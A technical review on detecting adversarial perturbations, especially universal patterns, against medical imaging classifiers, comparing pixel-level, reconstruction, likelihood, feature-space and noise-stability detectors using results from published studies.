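Sharpness measures respond more to the attack. A common one applies a Laplacian filter, which multiplies each pixel by four and subtracts its four neighbours, and takes the variance of the result. If neighbouring values are independent, the filter multiplies their variance by 20. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels then contributes 500, and a pattern with a standard deviation of 5.4 adds 583, so in an image without anatomy the attack would more than double the measure. But a check for blur sets only a lower limit, because blur lowers the measure, and the attacked image easily passes. An upper limit could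 catch the pattern, but it would also flag many low-dose images, since halving an X-ray dose roughly doubles the variance of the noise.

### When an autoencoder's own error is larger than the pattern

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a smaller representation and then rebuilds the image from it. For anomaly detection, the defender trains it on clean images only and measures how badly it rebuilds a new one. With $a(x)$ for the rebuilt image, the usual score is the reconstruction error

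$$E(x)=\|x-a(x)\|_2.$$

*MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of anomaly detectors for medical images, describes reconstruction as a dominant strategy. This strategy is based on the assumption that a network trained only on normal images will reconstruct abnormal regions poorly.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) applied the idea to adversarial examples, using small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. To set the threshold without any attacked images, the defender chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, computes the error for a separate set of clean images, and takes the highest threshold that keeps false alarms within that rate. In its tests of this detector, the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses a rate of 1% for handwritten digits and 5% for its other datasets.

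Whether the attack raises the error depends on what the autoencoder does with the pattern. If it removes the pattern completely, so that $a(x+\delta)=a(x)$, the pattern adds to whatever the autoencoder already failed to rebuild. The squared error then rises by about $\|\delta\|^2$, as long as the pattern doesn't resemble that leftover. If the autoencoder instead copies the pattern into its output, the error doesn't change, so the score doesn't reveal the attack. Real autoencoders remove some of the pattern and copy the rest.

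The table shows how much the squared error rises when the autoencoder removes the pattern completely. All sizes are root-mean-square grey levels.

| Error on clean images | Pattern of 1.0 | Pattern of 3.1 | Pattern of 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 38% | 117% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 29% |
| 33.5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The last row is based on a real study. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* reports an autoencoder for children's chest X-rays with a mean squared error of 0.0173 on validation images, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. That is a root-mean-square error of 0.13, or about 33.5 grey levels out of 255. The study tests attacks of five sizes on its classifiers, and four of them, up to about 26 grey levels per pixel, are smaller than the autoencoder's ordinary error. The study uses the autoencoder to clean images before classification,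 but it would do badly as a detector. If the squared error varied between patients with a standard deviation of 20%, and attacks raised it by 2.6%, the autoencoder would catch about 6.5% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Flagging images at random would catch 5%.

A better autoencoder has a smaller error, but random noise limits how small the error can get. An autoencoder that can reproduce the noise of each exposure can probably reproduce a fine-grained pattern too, so adding the pattern hardly raises the error. An autoencoder that reproduces only the anatomy leaves all the noise in the error. In the example with noise of 5 grey levels, this gives the first row of the table. The detector is then the same as the energy detector from the earlier calculation and has the same weakness when the dose varies.

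Reconstruction error alone detects perturbations in photographs only if they are large, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Meng and Chen themselves found it less effective when the error is small, and added a test that compares the classifier's output before and after reconstruction. They also run all unflagged images through an autoencoder before classifying them. According to *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), the detector handles large perturbations and the autoencoder repairs small ones.

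Methods for finding disease can also miss the perturbation because it is spread across the whole image. They often locate a lesion by comparing the image with its reconstruction, as the survey *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* explains. Suppose a lesion makes a square of 30 × 30 pixels 40 grey levels too bright. Its total squared error is about 1.4 million, and it stands out on a map of the errors because it is concentrated in one place. A pattern of 5.4 grey levels over a 299 × 299 image adds about 2.6 million, but this error is spread so thinly that no region looks abnormal.

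Reconstruction error can still be a useful detector with a better network. *Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging* (Park, Bayat and colleagues, 2020) tested several reconstruction networks on brain MRI slices. Half the slices were clean, and half carried an input-specific attack against networks that outline brain structures. Two autoencoders of the MagNet type had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58, close to guessing. A U-Net, which has direct connections that carry fine detail past the compressed middle of the network, reached 0.85 to 0.97, depending on which network the attack targeted. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the simple autoencoders' inability to handle large images. That fits the arithmetic above, although they don't compare the networks' errors on clean slices. The slices come from only 35 scans in one public collection,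 so they probably contain much less benign variation than a hospital's images.

### What a Fourier transform adds

Some detectors apply the same idea to the image's Fourier transform. The transform preserves the total squared error up to a constant factor, but it separates the frequencies at which clean images vary a lot from those at which they vary little. A network that learns the normal level at each frequency could respond to a small excess of fine detail that the anatomy would otherwise obscure.

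Park and colleagues got their best results by training a U-Net on Fourier transforms of clean slices. It had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99, but only when the lowest frequency was at the centre of the array. With the lowest frequency in its default position at the corner, the same network scored 0.53 to 0.54. Moving it adds no information, so the poor result came from the network rather than from a lack of evidence in the image, and a detector's failure is therefore weak evidence that an attack is undetectable.

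Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2024), in *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging*, used a similar detector to protect classifiers that grade dementia. Their attacks changed each pixel by at most 4 or 8 grey levels, similar to the universal patterns in the medical studies. They mixed clean images with seven kinds of input-specific attack, including several that concentrate on low frequencies. At 4 grey levels, the attacks reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 51.6%, and screening by reconstruction error raised it to about 91%.

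This is encouraging, but the figures appear to be the classifier's accuracy on images that pass the screen, and they come without a false-alarm rate. A detector that also discarded many clean images could produce the same accuracy. The choice of score also mattered a great deal. When Najafi and colleagues screened images by distances computed from the autoencoder's output, accuracy at 4 grey levels stayed within about three percentage points of its value with no defence.

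Another approach avoids the threshold by checking whether filtering changes the diagnosis. In Huang, Zhang and Song (2024), *A Novel Adversarial Example Detection Method Based on Frequency Domain Reconstruction*, a network encodes the image, adjusts its frequency components with learned filters and rebuilds it. The method flags the original image if the classifier assigns it a different class from the rebuilt one. Because the method uses the classifier's output as well as the pixels, it is only partly an input-level detector.

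Detection here depends less on the size of the change in grey levels than on whether the filter removes enough of the pattern to restore the original class. The method might well detect a fine-grained universal pattern, but a smooth one could survive the filter, and low frequencies caused most of the damage in the attacks on three-dimensional medical scans described earlier. The method also flags a clean image whenever filtering changes its class, which could happen if the diagnosis depends on fine texture. Huang and colleagues tested the method only on pictures of digits, house numbers and everyday objects, none larger than 32 × 32 pixels. Their FGSM attacks ranged from about 8 to 77 grey levels per pixel, so we can infer little from the results about fainter patterns on full-size X-rays.

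### Why a perfect model of clean images isn't enough

A generative model can assign a probability density to each image. The defender trains it on clean images and flags a new image if its log-likelihood, the logarithm of that density, falls below a limit such as the 5th percentile of clean values. This test is much less sensitive than one that uses the perturbation's pattern, although it seems more principled than reconstruction error because it uses everything the model has learned about normal variation.

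Suppose clean images follow a multivariate normal distribution and the model has learned it exactly. For an image of $d$ pixels, the log-likelihood of clean images then fluctuates with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$. Adding the pattern lowers it on average by $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which is half the square of $d'$, the separation that the best detector with a copy of the pattern would achieve. The separation for the likelihood detector is therefore

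$$\frac{d'^2/2}{\sqrt{d/2}}=\frac{d'^2}{\sqrt{2d}}.$$

For a 299 × 299 image, $\sqrt{2d}$ is about 423. A pattern that the informed detector separates by 20 standard deviations gives the likelihood detector a separation of only 0.95, for an AUC of 0.75. At 10 standard deviations, the informed detector is still practically perfect, but the likelihood detector's AUC is 0.57. The likelihood detector does worse because it adds up the variation in all 89,401 directions, nearly all of it unrelated to the attack, while the informed detector measures variation in only one.

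This penalty does not apply to strong patterns. In the example with independent noise, the likelihood score is equivalent to the energy score, so it detects even the 1-grey-level pattern if the model has the exact noise level, and degrades just as much if the dose varies. *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (2020) makes the general point, without the mathematics, that detection from clean images alone is hard because some adversarial medical images lie very close to clean ones.

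Real generative models can also miss benign shifts in X-rays. *AdverX-Ray* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) tested GLOW and a variational autoencoder (VAE) on such shifts, with no adversarial images. GLOW computes the log-likelihood directly, while the VAE computes a lower bound on it. Both models were good at detecting changes of dose or distance in X-rays of a test object, a clock, taken on a single machine. But they did little better than guessing at recognizing chest X-rays from unfamiliar machines.

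| Method | Test object, changed settings (average AUC) | Chest X-rays, other machines (average AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.888 | 0.560 |
| GLOW | 0.976 | 0.527 |
| AdverX-Ray | 1.000 | 0.962 |

Some of the results behind these averages are far below chance. When GLOW was trained on images from a Philips machine, its AUC was 0.189, meaning it assigned the higher likelihood to the image from another machine in about four out of five comparisons. Caetano and colleagues describe this as a known fault of such models. They can assign a smoother image a higher likelihood than a typical one, even if it comes from a source absent from the training data, so a detector that flags only low likelihoods would miss it.

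### A sensitive monitor of X-ray texture

AdverX-Ray, the method in the last row of the table, trains two networks against each other on clean X-rays from a single machine model. A VAE reconstructs small patches of these X-rays and generates new ones, and a discriminator learns to tell both from real patches. The reconstructed patches tend to lack fine detail, and the generated ones tend to have artefacts in it. The discriminator therefore learns to distinguish normal texture from both kinds of flaw, and the defender keeps only this network for monitoring.

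The discriminator scores an X-ray by averaging its scores for 64 random patches of 128 × 128 pixels from the central part of the image. The method also compares an image's patches with one another, because the network adjusts its calculations to the statistics of each batch. Caetano and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each of five machines, using 70% of that machine's 276 to 507 chest X-rays. They then tested whether each monitor could separate the remaining X-rays from those of 28 other machine models.

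The average AUC was 96.2%, ranging from 92.4% for the GE machine to 99.7% for the GMM machine. Using 16 patches lowered the average to 93.6%, and using 512 raised it only to 96.7%. Even with 64 patches, the two groups overlapped. When one kind of error was held at 5%, the other averaged 19.7%. On the test object, AdverX-Ray detected a lower dose at the same distance with an AUC of 99.5%.

These results show that one image can contain enough evidence to reveal a slight change in texture. A fine-grained universal pattern also changes the texture, so a monitor like this might detect it, but nobody has reported trying. "Adversarial" in the name refers to the two networks training against each other. Caetano and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations, although they compare the harm from a change of machine to that from an attack.

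The same results show why an alarm from such a monitor would be hard to interpret. A new machine or a lower dose can set it off with no attacker involved, because the monitor is designed to detect those changes. Raising the threshold enough to ignore them might also make it miss the attack. That risk depends on whether the pattern changes the texture more than a dose adjustment does, which AUCs for benign shifts don't measure.

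### Learning from attacked images

A defender can also train a detector on both clean and attacked images. This is ordinary two-class classification, and the training determines which pixel patterns count as evidence of an attack. The detector usually returns a probability that the image is attacked, and the defender flags the image if that probability exceeds one half or some other cut-off. Even a faint change can stand well outside normal variation if the detector has learned to recognize its texture.

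*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) compares five such detectors on images of 2,600 lung nodules in CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions in mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions in MRI scans. A VGG16 network classified each lesion as malignant or not. All three attacks were input-specific: FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps.

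Two of the detectors were large image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The other three were simpler classifiers (logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest) applied to features that a DenseNet-121 extracted from the image. None of the five used the internal activations of the VGG16 under attack. Joel and colleagues trained every detector on clean images and BIM attacks, then tested it on clean images mixed with each kind of attack.

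The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.004 or 0.008, which is about 1 or 2 grey levels if the pixels run from 0 to 1. Even the smaller PGD attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on MRI. The table gives the detectors' accuracy against PGD at 0.004 and then at 0.008.

| Detector | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
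| ResNet-50 | 100.0% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 90.0% / 92.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7% / 99.8% | 99.9% / 100.0% | 80.5% / 93.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.1% / 96.9% | 75.6% / 84.2% | 93.9% / 95.3% |
| Support vector machine | 92.6% / 96.2% | 74.4% / 82.0% | 83.9% / 84.1% |
| Random forest | 90.6% / 95.8% | 67.1% / 78.9% | 86.9% / 97.9% |

No detector did worse against the larger attack, and most did better. Below 0.004, detection became less reliable, but the attacks also did less damage to the classifier. Joel and colleagues conclude that attacks strong enough to be dangerous are usually detectable. That would help defenders if it also holds for universal patterns, since most of the patterns in the medical studies were several times larger than 1 grey level. But none of these tests included a universal pattern, which may have a different texture from a BIM attack.

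Accuracy on a mixture also doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 90% accuracy could mean a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0% to 20%. Another of their experiments suggests that the errors matter on MRI. They discarded the images that ResNet-50 flagged in a mixture of clean images and BIM attacks, classified the rest, and counted each wrongly discarded clean image as an error. Accuracy was 75.6% on CT and 76.4% on mammograms, close to the classifier's accuracy on clean images. On MRI it was 74.1%, 18 percentage points lower than on clean images, so the detector was discarding clean scans, missing attacked ones, or both.

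The size of the perturbations used in training affects which attacks such a detector can catch. Joel and colleagues found that training on smaller perturbations helps against small attacks, until the differences become too faint to learn. Meng and Chen describe the same problem in an earlier detector for photographs, which flagged many clean images when trained on slight perturbations and missed slight perturbations when trained on large ones. A defender who trains on attacked images therefore has to guess how strong the real attack will be.

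## Is the perturbation easier to detect inside the network?

A perturbation of a few grey levels can be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between patients' images. But a successful attack has to change the classifier's output, so the small change in the pixels must become a large one somewhere inside the network. A feature-level detector looks for it there.

The change grows because a neural network adds up many small contributions. Suppose a neuron sums 10,000 inputs with weights of +1 or −1. If each input moves up or down by 1 grey level at random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 100. If an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the sum shifts by 10,000. The early neurons of an image classifier each receive only a small window of the image, so in practice the change grows gradually over many layers.

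The last hidden layer turns the image into a list of numbers, its features $h(x)$. From these the network computes one score per class, the logit $l_k=w_k^{\mathsf T}h(x)+b_k$, and picks the class with the highest. With two classes, the diagnosis changes only if the difference between the two logits changes sign. If the original class leads by a margin $m$, the features must move by at least

$$\frac{m}{\|w_1-w_0\|},$$

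however faint the pattern in the pixels.

That movement need not look abnormal, though, because clean images of the other class also lie on the far side of the boundary. If an attack moved the features of a pneumonia X-ray into the middle of the region occupied by normal X-rays, it would change the diagnosis, and a detector at that layer would have nothing to find. Detection from features therefore depends on attacks landing where clean images don't.

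Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, offer a reason why they often do. Take a two-class network and an attack meant to turn class 0 into class 1. The attacker lowers the loss $J=-\ln p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability the network gives to class 1. For feature $i$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_i}=(1-p_1)(w_{i0}-w_{i1}).$$

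The first factor is always positive and the second is a constant, so every step of the attack pushes the feature in the same direction. The attack keeps pushing if steps remain after the diagnosis changes, so the features with the largest weight differences can end up far outside their normal range. With more than two classes, the direction stays constant only for features whose weight for the target class is at least as large as their weight for every other class.

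The proof covers the gradient but not how the features move, because the attacker controls pixels and the earlier layers limit how the features can respond. Yao and colleagues checked the movement on retinal photographs and found that different attacks, and different steps of one attack, shifted the features in similar directions. When they used an input-specific attack to raise or lower the average activation as far as possible, the features of retinal photographs and chest X-rays moved further than those of ordinary photographs.

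This applies to some universal patterns more than others. A pattern that targets the "normal" class pushes every image in the same direction. It has to be strong enough to change the most resistant images, so it probably pushes easy ones well past the decision boundary. The chest X-ray pattern that swapped the two diagnoses had to move some images one way and the rest the other, so there is less reason to expect those images to end up in a consistent outlying position.

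### Three scores for unusual features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the average for a class, in units of the normal variation in each direction. With $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ for the mean and covariance of the features of clean training images in class $c$, the usual score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

$$D^2(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

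The inverse covariance plays the same role inside the network as in the pixel formula, but here a defender can estimate it. A layer with 128 features has a covariance matrix with only 8,256 distinct entries.

Kernel density drops the assumption that each class forms one elliptical cloud. It asks how many clean training images of the same class have similar features:

$$\mathrm{KD}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x'\in X_k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(x')\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

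Here $X_k$ is the set of training images in class $k$, and $\sigma$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. A low value means the image is in a sparse region.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances $r_1,\dots,r_n$ from an image to its $n$ nearest neighbours in a layer:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_n}\right)^{-1}.$$

It estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. For points spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number of points inside the circle, so the estimate is about 2. If nearly all the neighbours are equally far away, as they are for an image far from every other, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is very high.

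### Near-perfect detection of input-specific attacks

The best-known evidence for feature-level detection in medicine comes from *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, by Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019). They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for three two-class tasks: diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. They attacked each network with FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a perturbation by optimization. BIM, PGD and CW each cut accuracy below 0.5% on every task without changing any pixel by more than 1 grey level.

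Four detectors then classified images as clean or attacked. Two used logistic regression, one on the kernel density and the other on the LID at each layer. The other two were ordinary classifiers trained directly on the features, one on the original values and the other on values rounded to a few levels. Each cell below gives the AUC against FGSM, then PGD.

| Detector | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
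|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.993 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| LID | 0.942 / 0.995 | 0.784 / 0.952 | 0.648 / 0.927 |
| Features | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.987 / 0.995 |
| Rounded features | 0.989 / 0.999 | 0.876 / 0.921 | 0.865 / 0.955 |

According to Ma and colleagues, the same kinds of detector often score below 0.8 against FGSM or BIM on ordinary photographs. They explain the difference using maps of the image regions that drive each prediction. Attacks on photographs shifted these regions to another part of the same object, such as from a cat's ear to its face, while attacks on medical images shifted them from the lesion to tissue irrelevant to the diagnosis. They add that the features of medical images are simple and occupy a small part of the available space, so a distortion stands out. The maps cover only a few example images. The explanation is compatible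 with that of Yao and colleagues, who put more weight on how far medical features can move.

None of the four attacks is universal. If the explanation is right, it should also help the defender against universal patterns, because a fixed pattern covers the whole image and, unlike an input-specific attack, can't be adjusted to where the lesion is in each patient. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute the high detectability reported by Ma and colleagues to changes outside the lesion, and describe an attack that alters only the lesion.

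The experiment's design makes its results look better than a hospital could expect. All four detectors were trained on attacked images as well as clean ones. Ma and colleagues also trained a detector on one attack and tested it on the others, but they used the same underlying images for training and testing, and a flexible detector can memorize the clean images. Its AUC of 1.000 in every case therefore may not show that the kind of attack hardly matters. On skin photographs, the detector did better on unfamiliar attacks (1.000) than in the ordinary test on new images (0.987 to 0.998), as one would expect from reusing images. The ordinary skin test was also small, with at most 107 clean images.

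Later papers have made the finding sound stronger. Yao and colleagues describe it as 100% accuracy, although the figures are AUCs and many are below 100%. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), a review of attacks on eye-disease classifiers, takes the study as its starting point and also repeats the claim by Hirano and colleagues that universal patterns hardly affect the data distribution. That claim doesn't contradict the study's finding, because it is about the effect of universal patterns on the images, while the study measured input-specific attacks in the features.

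### A universal pattern that collapses the features

The pathology study by Wang and colleagues provides the most direct evidence of how a universal pattern changes the features of medical images. It attacks foundation models, large networks trained on huge collections of tissue images, which hospitals and researchers use to extract features for many tasks. The attackers needed no diagnoses to adjust one pattern so that each attacked image's features were as dissimilar as possible from those of the original, measured by the angle between the two feature vectors.

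They then trained a linear classifier on the features of clean colorectal tissue images in nine classes and tested it on new images with the pattern added. A pattern computed on UNI2-h cut accuracy with that model to 12.27%, about what guessing among nine equally common classes would give. The same pattern also cut accuracy with models not used to compute it, from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath. The study covers seven foundation models.

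Before the attack, each kind of tissue formed its own cluster in the feature space. Afterwards the clusters merged, and the attacked images formed one tight group in a plot of the main directions of variation. The probabilities spread more evenly over the wrong classes, with no single class standing out, which differs somewhat from the dominant-class effect found in other medical classifiers. Wang and colleagues call for better defences but don't test a detector.

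Such a collapse is not necessarily easy to detect with a distance score, because the score rates one image at a time and tightness is a property of a group. The score depends on where the images lie. Averaged over many attacked images, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a given class is the squared distance of the group's centre from that class plus a term for the spread around the centre. A collapse reduces the spread term, which can offset an increase in the centre's distance.

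Suppose a layer has 128 features that are normally distributed within each class. Clean images then have an average squared distance of 128, and 98% of them fall between about 94 and 168. Now suppose an attack halves the spread in every direction.

| Distance of the group's centre from the class mean | Average squared distance of attacked images | Compared with clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | far too low |
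| 6 | 68 | too low |
| 10 | 132 | typical |
| 15 | 257 | far too high |

In the third row, the group has moved by 10 standard deviations, and the score still looks normal. In the first two rows, the attacked images look more typical of the class than clean images do, so a detector that flags only large distances would pass them all. Adding a lower limit would catch those two cases. Kernel density has the same weakness when the group lands in a dense region. LID depends on which images the defender compares with. A tight group far from all clean images gets a high value if its neighbours are clean, but may not if they include other attacked images.

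The pathology pattern may produce large Mahalanobis distances, because its search pushed features away from their original position. No wrong class dominated, so the perturbed group probably doesn't sit inside one of the clean clusters. But a wide angle between two feature vectors doesn't guarantee a large Mahalanobis distance, so someone would have to compute the distances to check.

### Scores that rate attacked images as more normal than clean ones

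Attacked images can look more normal to a detector than clean ones, at least when they are photographs. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 out-of-distribution detectors that work with an already trained classifier and need no attacked examples. All the attacks were input-specific: PGD, FGSM, DeepFool (which looks for the smallest change that switches the class) and a version of PGD confined to one square of the image. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUC below 0.06 against PGD that could change each pixel by up to 4 grey levels.

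The rows below come from that experiment. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for how far an image lies from the training data as a whole.

| Score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 |
| Highest class probability | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 |
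| Energy (all logits combined) | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 |

The energy score almost always rated the PGD image as more normal than the clean one (AUC 0.001). This is probably because PGD keeps strengthening the wrong class after the prediction has switched, and scores of this kind rate an image as more familiar when the prediction is more confident. Reversing the score would detect PGD but do worse than chance on FGSM and DeepFool.

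Lorenz and colleagues conclude that only the two Mahalanobis scores partly work, and their performance depends on the attack. The plain version is nearly perfect against PGD but no better than guessing against DeepFool. A universal pattern might resemble either attack. One that targets a class could produce confident errors that the energy score misses, while the score might detect the pathology pattern because its probabilities are more evenly spread.

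Ma and colleagues trained their logistic regression on both clean and attacked examples, so it could flag an unusually high density as easily as a low one. A defender with only clean images has to decide in advance whether high or low density counts as abnormal. The nearly perfect AUCs show that the features of attacked and clean medical images differ, but not that a detector trained only on clean images would detect the difference.

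### The layer matters as much as the score

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) measured the Mahalanobis distance at every stage of a network that classifies chest X-rays. They tested it on benign shifts in the data, not on attacks. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 to recognize fluid around the lungs using only X-rays without medical devices, then tested whether the distance could pick out patients with pacemakers. In another, they trained the network on men and tested it on women.

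| Where they measured the distance | Pacemakers (AUC) | Women (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| All layers combined | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| All except the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Best single layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

The distance at the last hidden layer, where most studies measure it, detected pacemakers barely better than guessing, and leaving that layer out improved the combined score. A plausible reason is that a network trained to find fluid retains little information about pacemakers in its last layer. But an attack must affect the last layer to succeed, so the poor result for pacemakers doesn't mean that this layer is a bad place to look for a universal pattern.

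Nobody can assume in advance that a particular layer will work well. The best layer for detecting pacemakers was different from the best layer for detecting X-rays of women, and Anthony and Kamnitsas could identify each only because they had examples of both. When artificial objects were added to the X-rays, grey squares were easier to detect in the earlier layers, while white rings were easiest to detect at another depth. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running several detectors at different depths and flagging an image if any of them flags it. This produces more false alarms. Four detectors that each flag 1% of clean images will together flag between 1% and 4%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

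The method also averages each feature over the whole image before computing the distance, which dilutes the effect of a small object like a pacemaker. A universal pattern covers every part of the image, so averaging might preserve or even strengthen its effect, as long as the pattern shifts a feature in the same direction everywhere.

### Adding noise and watching the prediction

Another approach tests how stable the classifier's prediction is, rather than examining its internal features. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add random noise to the image and classify it again. They reason that a little noise hardly changes the prediction for a clean image, but tends to change the prediction for an attacked image back to its original class.

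The detector adds to the image Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 (about 7.7 grey levels, if pixels run from 0 to 1) and records how much the predicted probability changes. It repeats this eight times and flags the image if the median change exceeds two standard deviations of the changes seen in clean images. The threshold can be set without attacked images, but the researchers used them to choose the noise level, trying five levels and finding 0.03 the best overall.

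The tests covered three architectures on chest X-rays of children, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, each with two classes. Averaged over FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, the method detected 94.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. Detection ranged from 81.7% for FGSM on retinal photographs to 99.8% for DeepFool on brain scans, both with a ResNet.

The averages leave out attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. With those included, on the full set of 624 chest X-rays, the ResNet version flagged 86.1% of the attacked images and 3.0% of the clean ones. Missing a failed attack does no direct harm to the patient, so the higher averages are a fair measure of protection. A hospital that wants to know whether someone is tampering with its images should expect a detection rate closer to 86.1%.

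Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also report that their method beat the Mahalanobis distance on every model. They measured the distance at three layers of two networks and at one layer of the third. This comparison is weak evidence about how well a distance score could do, because the choice of layer matters so much on chest X-rays.

### Would a universal pattern be as fragile?

The experiment includes no universal perturbation. Its iterative attacks were probably fragile because they stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which left each image just across the decision boundary. A universal perturbation is added in full to every patient's image, so many images will end up further across the boundary than is needed to change the diagnosis.

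Noise can undo an attack even though the network still receives the whole perturbation with the noise added to it. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say that the noise neutralizes the perturbation, but random noise has almost no component along any one fixed pattern. The chest X-ray pattern of Hirano and colleagues has a norm of about 1,630, and noise of 7.7 grey levels would typically cancel or reinforce less than half a percent of it. If the decision boundary were flat, the noise would push an attacked image further into the wrong class as often as it pushed it back.

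So the steady return to the original class must come from how the network responds to the mixture. An input-specific attack may find a narrow region of images that the network misclassifies, surrounded by images it still classifies correctly, so that any random step leads out of the region. A universal pattern can't rely on such a region around one patient's image, because it has to work on thousands of others. Alternatively, noise may drown out the network's response to fine texture, which would also weaken a fine-grained universal pattern.

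Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, found evidence that universal and input-specific perturbations affect a network differently. They gave a network for ordinary photographs an image alone, a perturbation alone, and the two together, then compared the logits. With a universal perturbation, the logits for the combination correlated more strongly with those for the perturbation than with those for the image. When the universal perturbation was designed to push images towards a chosen class, the correlation with the image was close to zero. With an input-specific PGD perturbation, the image had the stronger influence, and the perturbation alone produced logits much like those for noise.

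According to one paper, universal perturbations contain dominant features and "images behave like noise to them". If a perturbation keeps its effect when the entire photograph behind it changes, a few grey levels of random noise shouldn't disturb it much. But the result was weaker for nontargeted perturbations, and the main analysis uses one photograph and one network. The analysis also can't be repeated in this form on a two-class X-ray classifier, which has only two outputs, because the correlation between two lists of two numbers is always 1 or −1 unless the numbers in a list are equal.

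Xu and Singh (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied the effect of altering universal patterns for photographs before the patterns reach the classifier, and they describe random noise as having a relatively small effect compared with rotation. They altered the pattern and not the image, but adding the same noise to either gives the same sum. Standard universal patterns were still less robust than ones they had optimized to withstand such changes, so noise may weaken a standard pattern without defeating it.

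Work on input-specific attacks gives mixed evidence about how fragile universal perturbations are. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) finds FGSM the most fragile of the methods it compares and attributes this to FGSM's small changes across the whole image, which universal perturbations also make. But *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that perturbations optimized to work under Gaussian noise also survive rotation, blur and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones. The search for a universal perturbation is similar, except that it requires one pattern to work on many different images instead of under added noise.

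A universal pattern is probably harder to catch this way than the attacks in the radiology experiment, particularly on images that it pushes far across the boundary. The test also works only if the classifier's predictions on clean images stay fairly steady when noise is added. In the study by Hirano and colleagues, random patterns changed the classifier's prediction far more often on skin lesions than on chest X-rays. With noise of similar strength, a detector for skin lesions would either raise many false alarms or need a threshold so high that it missed attacked images whose predictions changed only moderately.

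## Which detectors were designed for universal perturbations?

A universal pattern stays the same from patient to patient, which a defender can exploit. The defender has the classifier and plenty of clean images, so they can compute universal patterns, add them to the images and train a detector on the result. This could greatly improve detection, because a detector with a copy of the pattern is far more sensitive than one without.

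The five nearly orthogonal patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest, though, that an attacker will probably use a pattern the defender has not computed. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), which deals with input-specific attacks, takes their near-orthogonality to mean that many universal perturbations "have little in common". Retraining a classifier on known patterns also gives limited protection against new ones. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the VGG-F network further on photographs carrying ten universal patterns, a new pattern computed against the retrained network still had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before retraining.

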